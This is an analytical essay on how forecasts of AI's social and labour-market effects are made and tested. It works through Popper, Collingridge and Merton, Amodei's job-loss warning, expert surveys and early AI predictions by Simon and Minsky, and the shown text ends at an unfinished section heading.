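# Forecasting the social effects of advanced AI from inside the field, and testing those forecasts from outside

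## What is being forecast, by whom, and where prediction reaches its limits

A social forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of how society will change because AI systems exist and people use them. It might predict how many trainees law firms will take on, how pupils will learn to write, or how elections will be conducted. A capability forecast is narrower and predicts only what the systems will be able to do. Many of the best-known forecasts of both kinds come from the people who build the systems, and much of the argument over them is about whether people who understand the systems also know what society will do with them.

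An insider is someone who works on advanced AI, or leads an organisation that does, and forecasts its effects. Most insiders belong to one research programme, whose members share methods, assumptions and the goal of building general AI. Their critics include economists, historians of technology and computer scientists, some of whom have worked in the same laboratories. The public takes part less often, though its members will live with the effects and tend to know their own trades better than insiders or critics do. Members of each group also disagree among themselves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

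Insiders' forecasts carry weight because insiders have private information and authority, neither of which has much to do with past accuracy. A laboratory can measure how much of its own research AI systems already do, and Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders who tried to infer this from indirect signals would do far worse. They also expect laboratories to hesitate before sharing such figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. As of early 2026, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2047 in the most recent large survey of AI researchers and about 2033 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which used an easier definition. Some leaders of the largest laboratories expected it in one to four years. Sarma and colleagues endorse no date, but they count these leaders among the credible forecasters and treat their view as a reason for urgency.

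Forecasts' influence on money and law is harder to trace. Sarma and colleagues write that quantitative models of AI progress increasingly shape investment. They also cite war games in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined general AI and how much time they thought they had. The people who supply those definitions and dates therefore have considerable influence on policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each have their own framework for adding safeguards when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, so the companies' expectations about which capabilities matter help determine which dangers the frameworks cover.

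Most of this advantage concerns capability. A laboratory sees its next model before anyone else does, but it has no similar early view of how hospitals or ministries will use that model. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said his own predictions were right about the technology and wrong about society.

### Three targets

People who argue about when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) will arrive are often forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they distinguish three stages. Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the ability. Societal transformation begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets,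 national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast transformation, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right.

It is unclear how long the gaps between the stages will last. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that capable AI systems could help speed up their own deployment. The two precedents conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly a capability can come into use, while electrification shows how long use can take to produce an economic effect. Fast adoption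 is therefore weak evidence that economic effects will follow quickly. Effects also do not always pass through all three stages in order. A system that can find weaknesses in other people's software, for example, may matter to national security before any product contains it.

The survey behind the 2047 figure shows how easily different forecasting targets can be confused. When researchers were asked about the "full automation of labor" instead of human-level machine intelligence, their median answer was 2116, which is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but their methods chapter lists the same gap as an effect of question wording. The second explanation is safer, so the 69 years is not a sound estimate of how long society will take to absorb the technology. The review also defines human-level machine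 intelligence in two ways, as machines outperforming people at every task and as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person.

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised the text. The researchers saw no systematic slant in the models' errors, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share. The use of models does not weaken the three-stage scheme, whose logic can be assessed independently, but it is a reason for a little more caution about the review's judgements of how credible the laboratories' leaders are.

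### Terms for making and judging forecasts

Most forecasting questions come with a fixed list of answers. "Will unemployment in the United States stand above 8 per cent in December 2030?" can be answered only yes or no. Open-ended questions have no such list. If someone asks what will change in secondary schools once every pupil has a capable AI tutor, a useful answer may name an effect that no questionnaire included, such as a change in what parents think a school is for. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, makes a related distinction between prediction, which looks for one likely outcome, and foresight, which explores a range of futures, including unexpected ones. Her claim that predictions close off the future by presenting it as fixed seems too strong, since a forecast of 30 per cent leaves the outcome open, and she herself counts probabilistic forecasting among the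 tools of foresight.

Forecasting is adversarial when people with reason to disagree with a forecast look for flaws in it. Suppose an AI executive predicts that software will halve the hiring of junior accountants by 2030. A labour economist who doubts this can object to the wording, choose the statistics used to judge the forecast, and name other possible causes, such as a recession, before either of them knows the result.

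A base rate is the share of comparable past cases, called the reference class, that turned out a given way. In an invented example, if 12 of 60 earlier predictions that a machine would soon replace the workers in a profession had come true, the base rate would be 20 per cent. A forecaster who gave the next such prediction an 80 per cent chance would need to explain what is different this time.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with strong calibration on resolved questions, but they add that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee good calibration on unprecedented events, and that AI experts have no track record of forecasting AGI. The same reservation applies to superforecasters,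 who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Pérez-Ortiz associates their skill with disciplined reasoning, readiness to update and careful use of probabilities.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about AGI to several cruxes, including whether present methods can achieve it, how abruptly capability would then rise, and how fast the technology would spread into everyday use (diffusion). Someone who expects slow diffusion can accept that technical progress will be rapid and still forecast a calm labour market for 2035. Evidence about how firms adopt software might change that person's mind, but more evidence of technical progress would not.

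### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The most sweeping argument against forecasting society comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *A Miséria do Historicismo* (the Portuguese edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*). His target was historicism, the view that social science should aim above all to predict history, and can do so by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath it. He thought he could refute it on strictly logical grounds, in five steps:

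1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, a social science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Historicism therefore has the wrong basic aim, and it collapses.

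The argument depends mainly on its second step. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives Popper's short defence of that step in English: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict the content of a discovery, a forecaster would have to state it and give grounds for believing it, and would thereby have already made the discovery. The post uses the internet as an example. A person who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

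Popper conceded that this argument is convincing but not a proof, and referred readers to a longer, formal proof. He argued there that no scientific predictor can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because any attempt produces the answer only after the event. He meant this to apply to human scientists, calculating machines, and whole societies of interacting predictors.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the steps with Thomas Malthus. Malthus argued that mass starvation was inevitable because resources were finite and the population was growing. The starvation he predicted did not happen, and he could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births.

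Popper himself limited this conclusion. His argument still allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics, and it rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the outcome. This second limit weakens step 3 considerably, because new knowledge influences some outcomes much less than others. For example, the number of forty-year-olds in 2045 depends mostly on births that have already happened, but how many of them work in accountancy depends much more on things that nobody knows yet.

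The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the distinction behind this restriction, between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and Popper denied that modern society is any of these. He also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which hold for a particular period of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

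Much AI forecasting rests on trends in this sense. Sarma and colleagues find a real predictive signal in the growth of computing power and in "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. By Popper's standard, both are trends rather than laws. The RAND researchers also treat them as trends. They largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, but they list events that could stop this, including tighter credit, shortages of computing power and a public backlash. A date for AGI based on such trends is therefore conditional on their continuing, and people tend to leave out that condition when they repeat the forecast.

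Popper's argument also does not rule out a rough idea of what is coming. An article at Mises Wire records the objection that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. This seems right, and it shows that Popper's second step covers only the content of discoveries. The forecast "By 2030 an AI system will complete a month of software work unaided" describes what a machine will do, but not how. A forecaster can give it a probability of 40 per cent, or give a range of dates, without knowing how to build the system. The same article considers a blunter objection, that people in the future will still know most of what we know now. They will, but Popper's premise concerns the growth of knowledge rather than its retention.

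Social forecasts remain more exposed to error than capability forecasts. AI's effect on accountancy depends on both the software and the ideas that accountants, their clients and the tax authorities come up with in response. Those ideas are new knowledge too. Malthus failed to foresee other people's inventions, and forecasters of mass unemployment or mass prosperity can do the same.

McDonough thinks that Popper's argument defeats theories that claim to be scientific, as Marx's did, but fails against Oswald Spengler's account of the decline of civilisations, which rests on intuition. Some insider forecasts are closer to Spengler's, because they rest on a researcher's feel for where the work is heading. Popper's logic does not show that such a feeling is wrong, but other people have no reasoning to check and can only wait for the forecast date. Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws*,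 his 1959 review of the book, that Popper had assembled "historicism" selectively, in a way that let him link it with totalitarianism. That may be fair as intellectual history, but it does not affect the second step of Popper's argument, which does not depend on who held the doctrine.

### Collingridge on the timing of knowledge and control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies and institutions have adjusted to it, and change has become slow and expensive.

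Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission judged that the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Everyone could see the dust, so the authorities could deal with it. Collingridge thought no one at the time could have predicted the car's much larger later effects confidently enough to justify restrictions.

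Collingridge looked for decisions that people can easily reverse when they prove mistaken, since he did not expect better forecasting to remove the dilemma. Sarma and colleagues come close to him when they ask governments for flexible plans with clear triggers for reassessment. Their advice on work, however, runs into the second half of his dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once its effects are clear. They suggest that labour and education policy can respond to effects that have already appeared in the economy, because this gives more lead time. If Collingridge is right, governments will have less lead time than they expect, because firms may have rebuilt their training and staffing around the software by the time a fall in junior hiring is unmistakable in the statistics.

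His argument describes a tendency and is weaker in places than Popper's. A company can alter an AI model for all its users overnight, which no car maker could do with cars already on the road, so the product may stay easy to change long after its launch. The habits, contracts and staffing around it are harder to change. The first horn also depends on how much knowledge a decision needs. A forecast that gives a serious harm a 30 per cent chance would hardly justify banning a technology, but it may well justify a precaution that is easy to take. Modestly reliable forecasts are therefore useful if somebody makes them early, while the precaution is still easy.

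### Merton on effects that people overlook

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked the more general question of why people's deliberate actions so often have results they did not expect. One cause was ignorance, some of it rational, since people have to act before they know everything and further inquiry takes time and effort. Another was error, above all the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", was wanting the intended result so badly that one does not consider what else will follow.

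Basic values can have a similar effect when people act on principle without considering the results. Merton's example was the history of Protestantism, in which an ascetic ethic of work and thrift produced wealth that then weakened the asceticism. He ended with public predictions, which can change the behaviour they describe, an effect now known as reflexivity.

Merton's list is much less discouraging for forecasters than Popper's argument. Some of the ignorance is unavoidable, but a person who does not share a forecaster's errors, interests or values can often see what the forecaster overlooked. This is probably the best theoretical reason for letting critics and members of the public work on an insider's forecast. A company that needs its product to succeed has an immediate interest in the intended effects. Critics also have interests and values, and can overlook benefits as readily as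 a company overlooks harms. Nobody can work out from the list how often forecasters miss an important effect, or how large the missed effects tend to be.

Merton also warned about judging these cases afterwards, because people can say they intended the result all along, like a rider who falls off his horse and insists he was only dismounting. To show that nobody anticipated a consequence, we need to know what people expected beforehand. A forecaster who was vague enough at the time can later claim to have expected almost anything.

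## Wording a social forecast so that it can turn out wrong

To rule out such claims, a forecaster has to write down before the event how to decide whether the forecast came true, which forecasters call the resolution criteria. For a social forecast, the criteria specify seven things: the quantity, the population, the date, the comparison with a world without AI, any condition, the probability, and the source of the data. Few people who make predictions in interviews specify all seven. Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs, one of the best-known social forecasts by an insider, leaves most of them unspecified.

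In May 2025 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave an interview to the news site Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as warning that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and that unemployment could "spike" to between 10 and 20 per cent within "one to five years". The closest direct quotation describes a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 per cent a year, the budget balances and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind.

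The range shrank as other writers repeated it. The economist Luis Garicano, for instance, writes of unemployment going "as high as 20%" within five years (Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*), keeping the most alarming figure and leaving out the 10 per cent.

### The seven choices

Taken literally, Amodei's quoted sentence was already true before ChatGPT was released. In November 2026, 61.8 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over were in the labour force, and 4 per cent of those were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). So about 41 per cent had no job, most of them because they were retired, studying or otherwise not looking for one. Amodei presumably meant the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are available for work and seeking it. But that rate can fall even when employers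 cut jobs. In the same month, it slipped from 4.1 to 4 per cent while employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by 178,000.

"Wipe out half of all jobs" is harder to define, since it might mean layoffs, fewer people employed, or fewer vacancies. In Axios's account, firms would first stop creating new jobs and stop filling vacated ones, and only later replace existing staff with software. Anyone who tracked only layoffs would therefore notice the losses late.

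The population is just as loosely defined. Axios mentions technology, finance, law and consulting, but American employment statistics have no category for entry-level jobs. Researchers often use age instead, which leaves out a 40-year-old who has just retrained and includes a 24-year-old who already manages a team. The size of the group matters because it determines how much the predicted job losses would raise unemployment. Suppose the United States has 12 million entry-level white-collar jobs (an invented figure), half of them disappear, and everyone who held one of the lost jobs becomes unemployed. With the labour force of November 2026, unemployment would rise to about 7.6 per cent. The warning would be fully right about jobs but wrong about unemployment, so the two claims need separate forecasts.

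"One to five years" from May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei used the same span again in a January 2026 essay, which moves the end of the window to January 2031. If critics always score the latest version, the deadline moves later with each interview. It would be fairer to judge each statement by its own date. The forecaster also has to say how long a "spike" must last, since one bad month is very different from two bad years.

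Forecasters most often skip the choice of comparison, perhaps because it is the hardest. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009 and passed 14 per cent in April 2020, and AI had nothing to do with either. A recession in 2028 could make Amodei's forecast look right even if AI did not cause the rise in unemployment. AI can also create jobs while it removes others. American construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 from January to October 2026, after cutting jobs the year before, and Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributed part of these gains to data centre construction.

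Researchers usually deal with this by comparing occupations. If unemployment rises by 3 percentage points in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and by 2 points in occupations where it can do little, the extra point may be due to AI. The comparison is useful, but people who lose jobs in the first group may compete for jobs in the second and raise unemployment there too, which shrinks the difference. Researchers also can't use the difference to work out how much AI has changed total national unemployment.

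Amodei attaches a condition to his forecast of capability. In the January essay he wrote that if exponential progress continued, which he called "not certain", AI would outdo people at essentially everything within a few years. A condition like this needs its own test, because the forecast no longer applies if the condition fails. The condition also should not be so strong that it nearly guarantees the outcome. "If AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, demand for human labour will fall" is close to true by definition. Government action might be another condition, because Amodei spoke out to make governments prepare. If they do prepare and the predicted harm doesn't occur, it is unclear whether the forecast was wrong.

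The word "could" also makes a forecast hard to refute. Someone who gives mass unemployment a 2 per cent chance and someone who gives it 60 per cent can both say that it could happen, and both can say so again in 2030 if it hasn't. A probability would not make a single forecast refutable either, unless it was close to 0 or 100 per cent, but other people could score it together with the forecaster's other probabilities.

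Finally, a forecast needs to name its data source, down to the particular release. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its November figures, it cut its estimate of jobs added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. A forecast of "at least 50,000 new jobs in September" would have been right before that revision and wrong after it. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November. Employers cut 6,000 instead, so the economists missed by 96,000. Everyone could see the miss on the morning of the release because the quantity, the month and the source were all clear beforehand.

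Company announcements would be a poor source for checking a forecast of job losses from AI. Thubron, in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, counted more than 115,000 technology layoffs by late May 2026 and noted that firms reportedly tied many of them to AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks some executives blame AI only "to sound smart", according to an AFP report in Japan Today. Huang has an interest here because his company sells AI chips, but he has a point about timing, since some of these firms were already cutting staff two years earlier, when AI could do much less.

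### Three forecasts Amodei could have made

With those choices settled, the warning might become:

1. *Unemployment.* In at least three consecutive months between May 2026 and May 2030, the US unemployment rate, as the BLS first publishes it, will be 10 per cent or higher.
2. *Young workers.* Between May 2025 and May 2030, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, on a list fixed in 2025, will fall by at least 50 per cent relative to the same age group in the least exposed fifth. A named set of payroll records decides.
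3. *Exposed occupations.* Over the same five years, unemployment in the most exposed fifth of occupations will rise by at least 5 percentage points more than in the least exposed fifth, in BLS data.

Each forecast still lacks a probability, which only Amodei can supply. The thresholds in the forecast on exposed occupations are guesses at what he would accept, and he might reasonably reject them.

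The unemployment forecast is a long way from coming true. The rate was 4 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). With a labour force of the same size, a rate of 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. But only six of the forecast's 48 months had passed. Someone who began with a probability of 30 per cent, spread evenly over the 48 months, should have lowered it only to about 27 per cent by then. Someone who expected the losses to build up gradually has reason to lower it further, because some of the build-up should by now be visible in the national figures.

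Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment among the exposed workers had not worsened relative to the others, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. This is a fairly direct test of the forecast. The gap between the groups would have to reach 5 points for the forecast to come true, and so far it is about zero.

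McCrory also made a forecast, saying he did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher" a year later, "at least not because of AI". Unlike most reassurances, this has a date, but "noticeably" has no threshold and there is no agreed way to decide whether AI caused a rise. If unemployment stood at 5.5 per cent in July 2027, McCrory and Amodei could argue indefinitely about whether the forecast had been wrong.

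### The dispute over young workers

The forecast about young workers has the most supporting evidence, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. The paper updates the Stanford research known as "canaries in the coal mine". McCrory agrees that hiring of young people in exposed roles has softened. The OECD is more cautious. Its 2026 Employment Outlook describes the evidence linking generative AI to young people's difficulties as mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*.

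Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to measure. McCrory's reassuring result is about unemployment by occupation, while the Stanford result is about employment by age, so both can be right. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in these data, so a comparison by occupation tends to miss the person Amodei was worried about. Another graduate might give up on law firms and take a restaurant job, which lowers employment in law without raising unemployment.

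The cause is harder to establish. American employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, the fewest outside a recession since 2002, which Hindustan Times attributes to uncertainty over trade policy. When firms stop hiring, newcomers suffer first, with or without AI. Comparing young people across occupations removes the effect of anything that hit them all equally, but not of causes that hit occupations exposed to AI harder, such as cutbacks at technology firms that overhired in 2021 and 2022.

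Junior hiring in exposed occupations does seem to have weakened, and AI is probably part of the cause, though nobody has shown how much. Even if AI explained the whole 19 per cent, the fall would be well short of half, and some of it came before Amodei spoke. Critics who point to the national unemployment rate are answering a different claim. Garicano is right that a rate of 4.1 per cent shows no sign of a jobs apocalypse, but it would also show little sign of a few million juniors having trouble getting started.

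### How the warning changed in 2026

Amodei repeated the 50 per cent figure at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In the essay that followed, Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. "Will" is firmer than "could", but disruption is a much weaker outcome than job loss. A junior lawyer who keeps her job but now drafts contracts with Claude and checks them afterwards has had her job disrupted.

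In May, Amodei told a finance-industry event that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands until people are ten times as productive. He referred to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated the remark as a change of story. The tone did change, but the remark contains no forecast of employment. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, the number of lawyers stays the same only if clients buy ten times as much. If they buy four times as much, 60 per cent of the jobs disappear, which is worse than the original warning. Amodei also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might bring "big disruption".

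The AFP report also changed 90 per cent of *the job* to 90 per cent of *jobs*, with the remaining tenth left to human workers. Amodei had described most people keeping a changed job, but readers of the AFP version could easily conclude that he expected most people to lose theirs.

In June Amodei was more pessimistic again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, though he denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". The word "enduring" is new. A spike in unemployment to 12 per cent that faded within a year would bear out his 2025 warning but not this one. Anthropic published an economic plan at the same time, with responses for unemployment of roughly 5 per cent, roughly 10 per cent and "unprecedented" levels (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). This is a sensible way to plan, since a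 government can act on the rate it observes without having predicted it. But Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three levels, so readers can't tell from the plan which one the company expects.

Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in May, saying he had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said his "intuitions were just off", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He now puts more weight on the human part of work. He had let an AI answer his messages for a while, but went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person. He added that the danger he had warned about "still may" come.

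Altman's admission is more useful than most because he says the technology arrived roughly as he expected, so he cannot blame the failed social forecast on slow technical progress. But it is impossible to say how wrong he was. In 2023 he said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", which gave no number or date and would be true if a single job were lost. When he conceded, he did not say what figure, if any, he had expected for 2026.

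Observers offer two explanations for the softer tone: both men may have responded to the evidence, which had indeed turned out milder than they feared, or pessimism may have become bad for their companies. AFP pointed to growing public hostility and to the stock-market listings that both companies were expected to pursue (Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026). Lichtenberg mentioned Anthropic's lawsuit with the Pentagon and its troubles with regulators.

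Evidence is enough to explain Altman's change, though it does not rule out a commercial motive. That motive fits Amodei less well, since he went back to predicting lasting job loss in June, five months before his company's listing. In 2025, critics accused him of frightening people to advertise his product. If alarm and reassurance both count as marketing, supporters of the commercial explanation need to specify when a company would choose one over the other. They have not done this, and their explanation needs resolution criteria as well.

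### Two milestones 69 years apart

Professional survey designers also have trouble with wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median forecasts were 2047 for human-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, but the definitions are closer than the dates suggest. Human-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, while full automation means that, for every *occupation*, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply.

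The researchers, taken as a group, put full automation of occupations 69 years after the milestone for tasks. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come no later than machines that can do every task. Slow adoption is a weak explanation for the gap, because the researchers were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both milestones.

Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the reason for the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and people asked about occupations first had to give dates for particular ones. Thinking about surgeons and shop assistants one at a time may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. The gap is also much smaller for the earlier dates in the forecasts. The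 researchers surveyed gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching the task milestone by 2027 and the occupation milestone by 2037.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents received a probability, such as 50 per cent, and named the year, while others received a year and named the probability. In principle both groups were describing the same beliefs, but those who started from a year tended to imply later dates.

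The dates have some value, although some critics conclude that they are worthless. The median answer to the question about tasks fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, and because the wording stayed the same, the change does suggest that opinion moved. But asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the median by about five times that 13-year shift. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the year in which researchers expect machines to replace workers is relying on the question about tasks, while the question about occupations gives a date in the next century.

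### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The "moderate" scenario lies between them.

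No database records which scenario has happened, so the institute let the panel decide. Forecasters predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the *best match* for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. In its report and in a post for a wider audience, the institute presented these figures as the chance that each scenario would occur.

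A critic noticed that this is a different quantity. One forecaster might be sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another might think there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so spectacular that every panellist votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23 per cent, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote, while the second thinks it has a 23 per cent chance. The institute also published narrow margins of error, from 22.1 to 23.7 per cent for the experts, but these show only how precisely it had measured the average answer, not what the answer meant.

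The "best match" wording causes a separate problem. If AI in 2030 has outclassed every software engineer but has cured no cancers and written only mediocre novels, a panellist may still find "rapid" the closest of the three descriptions. "Rapid" can therefore get many votes even if most of its description is false. The chance that the whole description comes true cannot be higher than the chance of its least likely part, and may be far lower than 23 per cent.

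Connacher Murphy of the institute accepted that the figures needed the "best match" qualifier and promised to add it to the report. The critic gave him considerable credit for this but still found the idea of forecasting a future vote confusing. Benjamin Tereick, who does not work for the institute, thought the original wording only slightly inaccurate. He may be right if most panellists ignored the instructions and simply gave the probability of each scenario. But one participating forecaster admitted misdescribing the question, so it is hard to know which question the panellists were answering when they gave the forecasts that averaged 23 per cent.

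The panellists' written reasons show the same difficulty. One panellist thought the moderate scenario was "completely achievable even today" if firms integrated existing technology properly. The critic found this view almost impossible to understand. The two may disagree about AI, or they may have interpreted the scenario's description differently. Asking separately about the prize-worthy novel, the software engineer and the cancer cure would help to show which. For the vote itself, the institute could ask for the probability that more than half the panel will choose "rapid", which readers would be much less likely to misread.

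## Using the record of earlier predictions as a starting point

A clearly worded forecast still needs a probability, and a forecaster can start with the base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. Finding that rate requires deciding which past forecasts count as similar, collecting them regardless of how they turned out, and grading each by its original wording and date. The most famous predictions about AI show that each of these steps is harder than it sounds in this field.

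### Simon, Newell and Minsky

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length, including its four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

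The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The others are harder to grade, because Simon and Newell did not say who would decide that a theorem was important or which critics had to like the music. On a generous reading, the music prediction was nearly true when Simon made it. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon mentioned a "competent judge" who found the results aesthetically interesting.

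The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately attacked the predictions as incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958). Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) reports that in a 1994 interview, Simon said everything had come true except chess, where he had been off "by only a factor of 4". In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. By Simon's count, then, three of the four predictions came true, but possibly none did by his deadline of 1967. The stricter count is the better guide here because the deadline was part of the predictions.

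Simon's best-known line is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, when he published a collection of his essays on automation. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon says that people would keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This reading seems too generous to Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines are better at all of them. Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less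 than 25 years, which was wrong whether counted from 1960 or 1965.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the forecast ran to 1997, when the problem was plainly unsolved. He had been more careful in 1961, saying only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Because he said "may", no outcome by his death in 2016 could have proved that earlier forecast wrong.

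The most extreme Minsky quotation is also the least reliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons for doubt. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach accused him of making up quotations. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot that could explore the moon, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Although Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the forecast, anyone counting early predictions should leave it out, or give the base rate with and without it.

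There were also few of these forecasters, and some of them made more than one prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Counting both as failures partly counts the same person's judgment twice.

### Simon's forecasts for jobs and managers

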